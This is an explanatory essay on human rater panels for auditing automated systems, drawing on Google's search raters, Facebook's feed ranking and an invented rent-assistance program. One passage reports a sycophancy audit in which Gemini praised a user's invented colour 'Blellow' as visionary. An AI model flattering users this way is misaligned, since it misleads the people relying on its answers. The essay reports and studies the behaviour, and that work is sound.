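# Human rater panels for checking whether automated systems still serve their stated purpose

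## What a rater panel is and what it is meant to detect

A rater panel is a large group of trained people who judge a sample of a system's outputs against one written standard. Their pooled scores measure how well the system does its job. Search engines are the best-known users. When Google tests a change to its ranking, for example, it has thousands of people compare search results under common guidelines. A panel could in principle also check whether automated decisions about people, such as refusals of a benefit, still serve the purpose of the law or charter behind them.

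A panel has four parts. The sample is a set of items (single outputs, such as a search result or a decision on an application) chosen to represent everything the system produces, not only the cases people complained about. The raters are trained, partly to set their own tastes aside; Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2019) includes the heading "Raters Must Represent the User". The rating standard is a written document that sets out what they should judge and how to score it, so that they don't simply report their own opinions. Pooling combines thousands of small judgements into a score for the whole system.

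### Where the method came from

In the 1960s Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, used human judges to compare ways of indexing documents. They judged which papers in a fixed collection were relevant to each question on a list. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, still work this way. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard setup as a fixed body of documents, a set of queries, and relevance judgements by trained assessors, from which researchers compute aggregate scores such as precision, the fraction of retrieved documents that are relevant.

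The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied the method on a much larger scale in the 1990s with its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of competing search systems. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) describes part of the 2024 round. Nineteen teams submitted 77 sets of ranked results. For each question, NIST merged the top 20 passages from each set into one pool, and its assessors graded every passage from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (dedicated to the query and containing at least part of an answer). The pools for the 27 questions judged entirely by hand averaged 332 passages, or roughly 9,000 judgements in total. TREC's assessors have included retired intelligence analysts, and web search companies hired editors for the same kind of work.

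Search is unusually well suited to rater panels. A passage that answers the question gives the searcher most of what they wanted, and a rater can see that on the page. A decision to refuse someone rent money is harder to judge, because what matters is whether that person is evicted, which is only known weeks later and can't be seen in the decision itself.

### Purpose and target

A rater panel is meant to detect a gap between a system's stated purpose and its operating target. The stated purpose is what the system's makers or owners set it up to achieve, as they wrote it in a law, charter, contract or product specification. The operating target is the measurable quantity or rule that the system actually follows.

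Facebook's News Feed is one example. Zhang and Chen (2016), in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*, described its goal as showing people the "stories that matter most" to them. Software cannot directly measure what matters to someone, so likes, clicks, comments and shares had long been among the main factors in the ranking. Facebook also asked over a thousand people a day to rate their experience, and surveyed tens of thousands more, asking them to rate from one to five stars how much they had wanted to see each story. These ratings identified stories that people wanted near the top but did not click or comment on. Facebook called the smaller group its Feed Quality Panel, but it was a panel only in a loose sense, because its members gave their own opinions and applied no shared standard.

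Suppose a city pays rent assistance under an ordinance whose stated purpose is to keep tenants in their homes after a sudden loss of income. The city's automated system approves any tenant whose average income over the past twelve months is below a fixed limit and whose landlord has sent a written notice of overdue rent. Those two conditions are the operating target.

A target can be a poor stand-in for a system's purpose from the first day. In the invented city, the system refuses a tenant who earned a decent wage until she lost her job five weeks ago, because her twelve-month average income is above the limit. The council wrote the ordinance for people in her position. The error comes from choosing the wrong measure and involves no cheating or malfunction.

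A target that was sound when it was set can also become outdated. If rents in the invented city rise by a third and the income limit stays the same, the system will turn away people whose income would have kept them safe when the council set the limit but no longer does. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, discuss the statistical version of this problem, called temporal drift or domain drift, in which a model that performed well on old cases may do worse on new ones because claimants, officials and circumstances have changed.

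In the last route, people learn what the target is and adapt to it. In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour interaction between friends and family, to strengthen bonds and improve well-being. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported the points system behind the change from internal documents. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Publishers and political parties noticed, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative, explicitly because of the new ranking. The change was working by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed the fall in comments slowing and the number of daily users mostly improving. But in surveys that summer,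 many users reported that the quality of their feeds had dropped.

This case calls for some caution because several of the complaints came from publishers and parties that were losing reach, and one internal memo also recorded that users found posts from close connections more meaningful. Still, it fits the pattern a panel is meant to catch, in which the number the system optimizes does not fall but people's judgement of the product does.

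The general principle is Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart put forward in 1975 in connection with monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) adds that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Comments may well have been a fair sign of interest in 2017, but once they earned 30 points, publishers had a reason to write posts that would attract them.

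Adaptation can come from a system's makers as well as from its users. In their summer 2026 essay *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco recall that Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them.

A single round of ratings will show a gap but not its cause. Repeated rounds help somewhat. A score that was low from the start points to a bad stand-in, while one that started high and fell points to changed conditions or adaptation. Telling those two causes apart takes other evidence, such as who has started applying.

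### Two questions about the same decision

Raters can judge an item in two ways. In a rule check, they judge whether the output followed the system's rules. In a purpose check, they judge whether the output served the stated purpose, whatever the rules were.

In the invented city, refusing the recently unemployed tenant was correct under the rules because her average income was over the limit, but it did nothing to keep her in her home. If a keying error lowered another tenant's recorded income, the city might pay him and prevent an eviction caused by a sudden layoff, which would serve the program's purpose even though it broke the rule. When the target itself is wrong, a panel that checks only whether the system followed the rules could give it a perfect score every quarter while the people it was meant to help lose their homes.

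One fair objection to purpose checks is that rules often carry compromises that a one-line statement of purpose leaves out. Perhaps the council chose the twelve-month average because the money would run out otherwise, or because one bad month is easy to fake. A rater who marks the refusal as a failure may be overriding a choice that elected councillors made deliberately. A poor purpose score does not prove that a decision was unlawful, or even unwise. It helps the system's owners see where their rule works against their stated aim, so they can defend the rule or change it. This only works if judgements about the rule and the purpose stay separate, because a blended score would hide the conflict between them.

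Reliability is how consistent the ratings would be with other raters or on another day. Validity is how well the ratings measure what their users say they measure. A panel can be very reliable but have little validity. If the invented city asked its raters whether each refusal letter was polite and complete, they would probably almost always agree, and the city would learn next to nothing about evictions. Pooling ratings reduces the effect of random disagreement, since one rater's harshness and another's leniency tend to cancel, but it does not correct a mistake that all the raters share.

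### What other checks catch and miss

Most organisations already have some way of finding out that a system has gone wrong, so a rater panel is worth its cost only if it finds problems that the existing checks miss.

User feedback is the cheapest source of evidence. Much of it is behavioural, and *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that clicks, retention and task completion show whether a system meets the goals of the organisation running it, which can differ from the user's goals. Complaints reflect the user's goals more closely, but they come only from people who realise that something went wrong and know where to write, while a random sample also includes people who don't complain. Users do notice problems that no rating standard anticipated. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) collects 15 cases in which ordinary people uncovered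 biased or harmful behaviour through normal use, in systems ranging from image cropping to credit scoring. Similarly, when Rezk and colleagues invited 21 people to three workshops to examine a search tool, the participants raised harms and questions of accountability that relevance scores leave out. However, participants came to trust the more capable of the two ranking models, looked at its results less critically, and missed deliberate manipulations of the ranking.

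Unlike a panel, an appeal can take account of new facts and correct one person's case. But it starts only when someone contests a decision, and people rarely contest a payment they should not have received. Appeals are also poorly suited to correcting repeated errors. Engstrom and Ho point out that when a claimant successfully challenges a denial of US disability benefits, that denial is reversed, which makes it hard to challenge the systematic fault that produced it. In the invented city, fifty successful appeals might look like fifty separate mistakes, but a panel that scored a few hundred sampled refusals could show that one rule caused most of them.

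Many agencies rely instead on an official who approves each decision before it takes effect. That person can stop a bad refusal in time, whereas a panel usually reviews decisions after they have been sent. But officials are prone to automation bias, the tendency to go along with what the computer recommends. Engstrom and Ho warn that such review must not be "a mere formality", and that reviewers need enough time and independence to disagree. Even a conscientious official reviews cases one at a time and generally has to apply the existing rules, so this review does not correct a bad rule. Raters who had no part in the decisions can check whether the official's review changes any of them.

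Labelling data for training can be the same task as rating for a panel, but the ratings are used differently. Upadhyay and colleagues note that relevance judgements serve both to train search models and to evaluate them. If engineers train a system on its ratings, the system gets better at producing what raters score highly, and a good score becomes weaker evidence that it serves its users. Google states that its ratings do not directly affect how a page appears in search. Facebook, by contrast, began in 2016 to rank stories partly by the predicted probability that a person would want to see them. This was a sensible use of the findings, since training improves a system and measurement alone does not, but it made the ratings somewhat less independent of the system they were meant to check.

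A technical audit starts from a suspicion. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of published algorithm audits, advises auditors to define the suspected problem as specifically as possible. This makes audits precise. Rezk and colleagues describe one in which researchers took identical CVs, changed only the names to suggest a different ethnicity or gender, and compared how a system ranked them against a job description. Raters looking at one CV at a time would very likely have missed a difference in ranking, because each ranking looks plausible by itself. But an auditor who tests the invented city's system for bias by name has no reason to look at the twelve-month average, while raters reading ordinary refusals would come across it within a day or two.

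### Who has proposed this for automated decisions

In 2020, Engstrom and Ho proposed something close to a rater panel, which they call prospective benchmarking. An agency that adopts an AI tool would set aside a random group of cases, have staff decide them in the conventional way, and compare the results. The Social Security Administration, for example, could switch off Insight, software that flags quality problems in disability cases, for a random set of cases. They concede that staff who learned the job with Insight may look only for the errors it flags, in which case close agreement between staff and software would hide what both overlook. Using the human decision as the standard also creates a problem for checking purpose. In the invented city, a caseworker applying the twelve-month average would refuse the recently unemployed tenant too, and the benchmark would record agreement.

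*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure that works more like a panel, for auditing large online platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Auditors would sample content, write a codebook for each kind of risk, have at least two people code every item, measure how well the coders agree, and send disputes to a team of experts. Some platforms already do part of this. YouTube has people review samples of videos to estimate the share of violating videos that its systems failed to detect, although Sekwenz and colleagues complain that it gives no sample size. In both the proposal and YouTube's practice, the coders mostly check content against rules, either the law or the platform's terms.

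Others have also asked whether systems still serve their purpose. Gasser and colleagues want platforms to periodically convene engineers, independent researchers and affected users to ask who is being harmed instead of whether engagement is up. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes a broader form of the underlying worry, that institutions and AI systems reduce what people value to oversimplified metrics. Neither work sets out a sample, trained raters or a pooled score.

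No well-known proposal for checking automated decisions about people combines a random sample, trained raters, a written standard and the original purpose as the yardstick. The case for combining them is an inference from search evaluation and from existing human reviews of benefit decisions.

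## How Google uses about 16,000 people to rate its search results

Google says openly that it employs raters, but much of what outsiders know about how it uses their scores comes from an antitrust case. In 2020 the US Department of Justice and a group of states sued the company for illegally maintaining its monopoly in search. On 18 October 2023 Pandu Nayak, a vice president who had led Google's search quality team for many years, testified about how the company decides that one set of results is better than another. His testimony for Google is in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)* (2023), and the government's cross-examination that afternoon is in the same court's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). Nayak was under oath, and the government's lawyer questioned him using Google's internal documents. He was also an executive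 defending his employer, so his figures need some caution where nobody outside Google can check them.

### From one rating to a score

Google starts with a sample of queries chosen to represent what its users search for. Nayak gave 15,000 queries as an example of a sample's size. He also discussed one query, "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy", that Google had used in evaluating DeepRank, a language model it was adding to its ranking system. Before the change, Google showed a reasonable page about filling prescriptions. Afterwards it showed a page from the federal health department on whether a friend or relative may pick up a patient's prescription, which is what the searcher was asking.

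A rater might receive this query along with one of the two pages. Her task also specifies a locale, the searcher's language and country, and Google asks her to judge on behalf of people there. Pharmacy rules differ between countries, so the American page would be little use to someone in Nigeria. Google hires raters all over the world, and Nayak put their number at about 16,000 or more. Location can matter within a country too. According to an internal Google newsletter from 2014, when people searched for "Norton Pub" on their phones, two of the three most-clicked results were about a pub in Rochester, New York, which didn't help anyone living elsewhere.

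The rater can score the page on two scales set out in Google's guidelines. For Page Quality, she rates the page on its own, from Lowest to Highest. She considers what the page is for, whether it could do harm, how good its main content is, and whether the people behind it have the expertise and reputation to deserve trust. Google sets a stricter standard for pages that could affect someone's health, money or safety, such as a page about medicines.

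Needs Met measures how well the page suits the query, on a scale from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets. The rater first has to decide what the searcher most likely wants. In the pharmacy example, both pages might earn a good Page Quality rating, but the one about filling prescriptions should score lower on Needs Met because it doesn't answer the question. A useless result fails on Needs Met however good the page is, but the two scales overlap slightly because Google tells raters to favour the higher-quality page when two are helpful.

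When Nayak testified, the guidelines ran to 160 pages. Google publishes them, and raters have to study them and pass a test. Google has revised them since, including in September 2025. Nayak called the guidelines "our product spec", a description of what search is meant to be. This is unusual, and convenient for Google, because the same document contains both the system's stated purpose and the rating standard. The invented city from the previous section has only an ordinance about keeping tenants in their homes, so somebody would still have to write a detailed standard for its raters.

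Google then combines the ratings for each query's results into a score for that query, and combines the query scores into a score for the whole set. This final score, called information satisfaction (IS), runs from 0 to 100. Nayak named relevance and reliability as its two main components but gave no formula. Google also tracks page quality as a separate metric and sets yearly targets for both metrics.

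Nayak admitted that defining a point of IS was "a little tricky". As an example, he said that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the score by roughly half a point.

Losing even a site as popular as Wikipedia would lower the IS score only slightly, because the score is averaged over many queries. Suppose, for simplicity, that it is a plain average over 15,000 queries. If 750 of them (5 percent) each lost 10 points, the score would fall by 750 × 10 / 15,000, or half a point. Most queries would lose nothing, because Wikipedia was not among their results or because another good page could take its place.

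Google also has its raters score the results of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, for the same queries. Nayak guessed that Google had led by three to four points at various times, or six to eight Wikipedias. Google may well be that much better. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), the same court called Google the industry's highest quality search engine, though it also found that the company had broken antitrust law. But the raters scored Bing against Google's product spec, so if Microsoft had a different idea of a good result, Bing would lose points for following it.

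### Testing a change to the ranking

Google's engineers use the panel mostly to test changes, which is cheap because Google keeps the ratings. Raters first score all the results that the current system returns for a set of queries. To test a change to the ranking, an engineer runs the same queries through the modified system. Raters will already have scored many of the results for those queries, and those ratings still apply even if the order has changed. Google sends only the new results out for rating, then calculates an IS score for the modified system and compares it with the original system's score.

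A chart shown in court recorded 616,386 of these experiments. Nayak explained that there were so many because an engineer could run one on her own machine with few or no new ratings. Google's public figures for 2023 list more than 700,000 experiments and more than 4,000 resulting improvements to search, or well over a hundred experiments per improvement.

Google also runs two slower kinds of test. In a side-by-side test, a rater sees the old and new results together and says which are better. Each comparison needs a new judgement, so Google runs far fewer of these tests. In a live experiment, real users see a mixture of results from both systems, and Google uses their clicks to judge which system did better. Live experiments need more approval than tests on stored ratings.

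In 2017, Google cut the click data used by its Navboost system from 18 months to 13. Navboost stores which results people clicked for past queries. Before making the change, Google ran an evaluation on a random sample of traffic, a side-by-side test and a live experiment. According to Nayak, they showed no meaningful change in search quality, and Google went ahead because it could process the smaller amount of data faster. When Google decides whether to launch a change, it weighs the results of human ratings and live traffic along with speed, computing capacity and added complexity. A better IS score makes approval more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

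Google still emphasizes testing when it publicly describes its ranking. In November 2026, it gathered its ranking documents into a single hub. *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles, Feedback & AI Training Control Documents* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that the new page of principles cites "rigorous testing" as the way Google upholds its standards. Google also gave site owners a place to report problems with ranking updates. It intends to use these reports to find systemic faults and does not treat them as appeals for individual sites.

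Stored ratings could also help test rules for decisions about people. In the invented city, raters could take a few hundred past applications and judge, for each one, how well an approval and a refusal would have served the ordinance. The city could then try a new rule, such as averaging income over three months, and score it immediately using the ratings it already had. It would need new ratings only when a rule produced a kind of decision that nobody had rated, such as a partial payment. However, the stored applications would not include tenants who read the old rule's income limit and didn't bother to apply.

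### Why Google does not just count clicks

Google pays raters even though clicks cost it almost nothing to collect and come from the people search is supposed to serve. When Google's lawyer asked Nayak why the company needed raters if it had live traffic, he replied that live experiments are useful but can be "extremely misleading", especially about the quality of pages.

His example was clickbait. A sensational headline attracts clicks even if the page behind it is poor. If Google moves such a page down, some users still go looking for it, and the live experiment records a loss although the results have improved. Across many changes, Google had noticed that page quality was "a little anticorrelated with clicks", meaning that small improvements in quality tended to come with slightly worse results in live experiments.

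Nayak gave no figure for the correlation, and he limited the claim to small changes. He thought better pages were good for search in the long run. His admission is still useful because he had access to so much click data. A company that promoted whatever did best in live experiments would gradually fill its results with clickbait while its own metrics improved. Facebook had a similar experience when it gave 30 points to a comment.

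Clicks have other weaknesses. People can only click on what Google shows them, so clicks can't show that the system missed a good page. A page published this morning has no clicks, while old pages have had years to collect them. Rare queries get so few clicks, if any, that a handful of accidental ones can skew the data. Raters can judge a new page or the results for a rare query as easily as any others.

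Google uses clicks heavily to produce its rankings, but it does not judge those rankings by clicks alone. Nayak said that clicks are important, and Navboost consists almost entirely of click data. The court's 2024 opinion describes Google using the enormous volume of data from its users to improve its results. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies, the court ordered Google to share some of its user-interaction data with qualified competitors, partly to take away an advantage Google had gained illegally.

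### Whether a higher score means more useful search

For years Google assumed that a higher score on IS, or on the metrics that came before it, meant a more helpful search engine. Nayak called this belief "almost an article of faith". Google eventually ran a study to test it.

Google's data scientists could not observe helpfulness directly, so they used the amount of searching as a substitute. They reasoned that people who find a search engine helpful will return to it more often and use it for more tasks. The team ran experiments in which the IS score changed and looked at how search use changed with it. Within the range they tested, each additional point of IS went with about the same increase in searching. Nayak found this remarkable because users did not know that Google had changed anything.

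The study reported how much people's searching changed when results got worse by one IS point, but Google redacted the number from the public record. Readers of the transcript therefore can't tell whether the linear relationship is steep or almost flat. The data scientists also warned that the line might not continue outside the range they had tested. If search became much worse, people might abandon it faster than the line predicted.

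Search use is also hard to interpret as an outcome. Someone who fails to find an answer may search again, so more searching can be a sign of failure. The reported effect counts against this, since people searched more when the results were better. But people also keep using products out of habit. The court found in 2024 that many users stay with the search engine preset on their device, so a decline in quality might change their behaviour late or not at all.

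It is also odd to distrust clicks and then validate the raters with another measure of behaviour. Search use is the better test because a click reflects a moment's curiosity, while a habit of searching builds up over many experiences, including disappointing ones. It is still an indirect test. The study is evidence that IS tracks something users respond to, but it would be stronger if Google published the size of the effect and let someone else examine the data.

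The invented city could copy the idea by checking whether tenants whose decisions scored well were still in their homes six months later. That outcome is much closer to the city's stated purpose than the amount of searching is to helpfulness.

### What the raters miss

Raters know less than many of the people they stand in for. In cross-examination, the government's lawyer gave the example of someone who wants to hang a 500-pound picture and has done similar work before, and who would therefore read the search results with knowledge that a rater may lack. Nayak agreed, but said that Google asks raters to put themselves in the place of a typical user, who has probably never hung anything that heavy either. The ratings would not show that an expert might want something more advanced.

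The lawyer then showed a slide from a 2019 internal Google presentation that warned, "Performance that rocks metrics may not impress users." The slide explained that users may have hours or years of experience with a topic, while raters have only a few minutes to grasp it. Nayak accepted that a system could score well on IS and still not be better for its actual users, although he pointed to the study of search use as evidence that this doesn't generally happen. In another internal document, a Google writer described raters as using language and common sense to "guesstimate relevance". That should work well for the pharmacy query, but it is likely to work less well for a programmer's question about an obscure error message, because a wrong answer may look as plausible as a right one to an outsider.

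Raters can also misjudge results by imagining the wrong device. In the 2019 edition of its guidelines, Google told raters to think of people searching on a phone when they gave a Needs Met rating. Most queries mean the same thing on any device, according to Nayak, but some do not. People who search for "Bank of America" on a phone are often looking for a cash machine, while people on a desktop computer more often want online banking. Google's 2014 newsletter found that desktop users who typed "Norton Pub" meant a publishing company. A rater who imagines someone looking for a pub on a phone would mark down the result that those users wanted. Nayak thought such mistakes did little more than make users scroll, which is probably right for a bank's home page.

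A single average can also hide a serious problem that affects only a small share of cases. If 1 percent of the queries in a set concern one illness, and their scores all fall by 20 points, the overall score falls by only 0.2 points. Sampling the important group separately makes such a drop visible. In April 2020, soon after the pandemic shutdowns began, Google's head of search asked for query sets and side-by-side tests on the main COVID queries. Nayak replied that his team already had a good set and had compared the results with Bing's. He said Google had done very well overall and the team was studying the cases where it had lost. In the invented city, people who have just lost their jobs might be a small share of all applicants, and the average score could be high even if the system refused nearly all of them.

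The panel measures only what Google has decided to value. The guidelines are detailed and public, which is more than most companies offer, but Google writes and revises them and uses them to evaluate its own work, so the IS score cannot show that the product spec is wrong. The score also works only for products that resemble Google's. When young people began to look things up on TikTok, Google studied how they used it but could not give TikTok an IS score, because watching videos in a feed is too different from reading a page of links.

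### How ratings reach the ranking anyway

Google says ratings do not directly affect how a page ranks, but this seems to clash with Nayak's testimony that three of its main ranking models, RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed, use IS scores as well as data from search logs. In cross-examination, he said Google trains RankBrain on queries and clicks, then fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on rater data. Google does the same with RankEmbed BERT, a later version of RankEmbed that is better at understanding language. Nayak agreed that Google could not train RankBrain on rater data alone.

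Both statements can be true. Suppose a rater gives a pharmacy chain's page a poor score for the query about collecting medicine. Google does not look up that score and lower the page's ranking. But if the score goes into the training data, it slightly changes how the model matches queries to pages. Nayak explained that these models apply what they learn from one query to others with a similar meaning. The rating could therefore affect how Google ranks thousands of pages that no rater has seen, and perhaps the pharmacy chain's own page.

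The influence has limits. RankBrain adjusts the scores of only the top 20 or 30 documents, because running it on more would take too much computing power. Google also combines each model's output with many other signals, such as page quality, in ranking functions that its engineers can understand. Nayak said that Google had deliberately not handed over its ranking to these models.

Raters also influence the ranking through the tests, because Google uses their scores to help decide which changes to launch. Raters have no direct effect on a website's ranking, so its owner need not worry about one bad rating, but raters' opinions still matter. The training also makes IS weaker evidence that search is getting better, especially if Google tests its models on the same queries it trains them on. Nayak did not say whether it does.

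## Turning a stated purpose into a question raters can answer

A statement of purpose is too general to hand to raters. A rater reading one tenant's file can't tell from "Prevent evictions" whether a particular refusal was a failure. An auditor has to turn the purpose into questions that raters reading the same file will mostly answer the same way, and that still capture what lawmakers wanted.

In the invented city, an automated system decides 40,000 applications for rent assistance a year, approving 30,000 and refusing 10,000. The council wants raters to give 600 of the refusals a rule check and a purpose check. The rule check is quick to write because the rules are exact. Raters only have to recalculate the tenant's average income and look for the landlord's notice. Nearly all the difficulty is in writing the purpose check.

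### Settling what the purpose is

The auditor should start with the text that established the system's purpose and copy the exact wording. Later descriptions are less reliable because their writers often describe what the system already does. If the invented city's housing department writes on its website that the program "pays eligible tenants", an audit against that sentence would repeat the rule check. When the original text gives little detail, its preamble and the minutes of the debate can help. If the council has since amended the ordinance, raters should use the version in force on the day of each decision.

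Many texts state several purposes. Suppose the invented city's ordinance also requires the city to stay within a fixed budget and guard against fraud. Raters can look for signs of fraud in a file, so fraud can have its own question. They can't judge the budget from a single file, because it doesn't show who else needed the money. The council can weigh the budget once it has the results. Some purposes conflict within a single case, such as paying quickly and checking documents carefully. The auditor then needs either a ranking of the purposes or a separate score for each.

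Other disputes are about what the words mean, such as whether a payment that delays an eviction by two months prevents it. If the rating standard leaves this open, each rater will choose their own reading, and the pooled score will mix several purposes. Whoever has the authority to set the purpose should choose the reading before anyone has seen a score. In the invented city, that is the council. The department that runs the system shouldn't choose, since it could pick the reading that makes its own record look best. The auditor can help by bringing the council a dozen sample cases on which the readings differ, because councillors may find it easier to say whether the program failed a particular tenant than to agree on a definition.

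Councils sometimes leave wording vague because they could not agree on anything more precise, and asking them again may not produce an answer. The auditor can then have raters judge the cases under both readings and publish both results. If 20 percent of the invented city's refusals failed under one reading and 18 percent under the other, the council could probably leave the dispute unresolved.

The auditor's choice of whom to consult also matters. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) looked at the criteria that domain experts, lay users and language models came up with for judging AI outputs. Lay users emphasised clarity, readability, format and tone, and paid less attention to technical correctness. By analogy, an auditor who wrote a standard only with tenants might focus too much on rude letters, and one who worked only with caseworkers might end up restating the rules.

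### Writing the questions and examples

Each question should be about something raters can look for in the file. For the invented city, the purpose check could have three:

1. On the day of the decision, was the tenant likely to face eviction within 60 days?
2. Did the tenant fall behind on rent because of a sudden loss of income?
3. Would the payment probably have let the tenant stay?

A refusal fails the purpose check if the rater answers yes to all three questions. The answers are still judgements, but raters can base them on the landlord's notice, the date of a dismissal letter, and the size of the debt compared with the largest payment the program makes. A refusal can pass even if the tenant is later evicted, for instance because she owed far more than the program could pay. The 60 days are a policy choice, so the council should approve them.

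The wording of each criterion also matters. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), which tries to learn experts' criteria from their comments on documents, requires criteria to describe what is in the work and avoid "should" statements. A rater can check whether "the file shows a job loss in the past three months", but can only give an opinion on whether "the system should consider recent job losses". In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), people refining criteria for an AI rater (a language model that scores outputs in place of a person) often made them more specific. Some defined their terms, and some final criteria included exclusions and examples. The invented city would likewise need to define "sudden loss of income", perhaps including a cut in working hours and excluding a planned retirement.

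Worked examples come next. An easy case, such as the tenant who lost her job five weeks before applying, shows raters what the question means. Cases near the boundary, such as a waiter whose hours fell by a fifth, are more useful. Each example should include the reason for its answer, so raters can apply the reasoning to files nobody foresaw.

If the answers are on a scale, every grade needs an example. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. Four AI raters scored 1,200 responses from 1 to 5, using a standard that described only 1, 3 and 5. Each rater gave a 2 or 4 in only 0.8 to 3.3 percent of its sycophancy votes, so in practice the raters used about three of the five points.

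People may also agree less when they have more grades to choose from. Five people rated 73 of the Gemini responses in the same audit. Keough measured their agreement with kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.58 on whether a response was sycophantic, but only 0.21 on the five-point score. The 0.58 excludes one pair of raters whose kappa was undefined, and counting that pair as zero lowers it to 0.52. Keough had earlier reported an agreement of 0.71 but withdrew it because he could not reproduce it. The raters were Keough himself, three relatives and one other person, so the figures are weak evidence about raters in general. They are still a good reason to try a yes-or-no question before a scale.

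### Piloting and revising

A standard usually changes after raters apply it to a first batch of cases, partly because people work out what they care about by judging examples. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched people grade the outputs of language models. Participants needed criteria to grade, but they also discovered and changed their criteria as they graded. The researchers called this criteria drift.

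More recent studies have found similar changes. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes people using a tool that scores text with a language model. One participant with a criterion for blood loss added the patient's age after noticing that blood loss is more severe in children. Another added criteria for opening hooks and grammatical errors after reading some of the essays. In *iRULER* (2026), participants found logical flaws in their own rating standards by applying them to real writing, then sharpened the descriptions of each level.

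Some of this change is learning, but some may be a reaction to whichever cases come first. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* reports that some of its participants' earlier themes became less prominent once they had seen outputs, and suggests that the concrete examples may have narrowed their attention. If the invented city's pilot happened to contain ten forged payslips, its raters might develop a standard mostly about fraud. The pilot cases should therefore be varied, and they should not come from the 600 refusals in the audit, or the auditor would be fitting the standard to the cases it will score.

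A pilot of about 50 files should be enough to start. Several raters judge each file alone and write a sentence explaining each answer. The auditor then reads the disagreements to see whether a rater missed a fact or the standard left something open. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* has sensible rules for revising the standard. It sharpens the boundaries between existing criteria before adding new ones, adds a criterion when a recurring concern has no place in the standard, and merges two only if they are true duplicates. Changes that alter the purpose rather than clarify it should go back to the council.

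Once the revisions stop changing many answers, the auditor should fix the standard, give it a version number and start the real ratings. If the auditor kept revising it during the audit, raters would judge the first hundred refusals by a different standard from the last hundred. The auditor cannot rely on raters to correct for this. Some participants in *Who Validates the Validators?* gave an output a bad grade to stay consistent with their earlier grades, although they didn't think it was bad. If a serious gap in the standard appears midway, the auditor has to issue a new version and have raters redo the affected items.

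### Choosing the form of the question

An audit usually needs absolute scores, because one version can win a side-by-side test while both are bad. Even if raters in the invented city preferred a new system to the old one in most cases, the council would not know how many refusals still led to avoidable evictions. Side-by-side tests are a good way to choose between two refusal letters or two proposed rules, because raters can notice small differences and don't have to agree on what counts as good enough.

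A single overall score is easy to publish and track, but it can hide what went wrong. Keough's main AI rater scored sycophancy and refusal separately, and the refusal score also produced a verdict of "refused" or "complied". That verdict explained only 29 percent of the variation in the sycophancy scores. In one test prompt, a user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and demanded to be told it was a breakthrough. Gemini called the user a visionary. The response got the worst possible sycophancy score, but the verdict was "refused" because the model had not agreed to anything harmful. A panel that recorded only the verdict would have missed the flattery. Asking several questions takes longer, and a rater's answer to one may influence the next, so a panel should ask only the questions it needs.

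The auditor also has to decide whether to show raters the system's decision. If raters see a refusal, they may look for reasons to justify it, much as people who see an AI's score tend to move towards it. If they don't see the decision, they can answer the three questions about the tenant, and the auditor can compare their answers with the decision afterwards. But hiding the decision doesn't help if raters know that every file is a refusal, so the invented city would have to mix in some approvals. For the rule check, raters can work out the correct decision before they see the actual one. They need to see the decision from the start only if they are judging how the system explained it.

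Raters should not see later outcomes while they rate, because they are judging whether the refusal made sense given what the city could have known at the time. If they know that a tenant lost her home, they will find warning signs in the file that looked minor when the decision was made. They may also overlook a real danger if they know that the tenant stayed, even if she did so only by borrowing from her sister. Records of what happened to tenants are a better way than ratings to find out whether evictions fell.

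### When more than one answer is reasonable

Many panels make raters pick yes or no even when they could defend both answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes two reasons this can happen. An item is ambiguous if it lacks context, as when a file doesn't show whether the landlord intends to go to court. A standard is vague if it doesn't fully define what raters are judging, as when nobody has decided whether a two-month delay counts as preventing an eviction.

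Forcing raters to choose one answer loses information. Suppose half the raters think only "yes" is reasonable for a certain refusal, 20 percent think only "no" is, and 30 percent would accept either. If those who would accept either split evenly, the result is 65 percent yes and 35 percent no. The auditor would see the same result if 65 percent thought only "yes" was reasonable and 35 percent thought only "no" was. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model of how raters choose, the auditor can recover the raters' full views from forced answers only if the standard tells raters what to do when several answers seem right.

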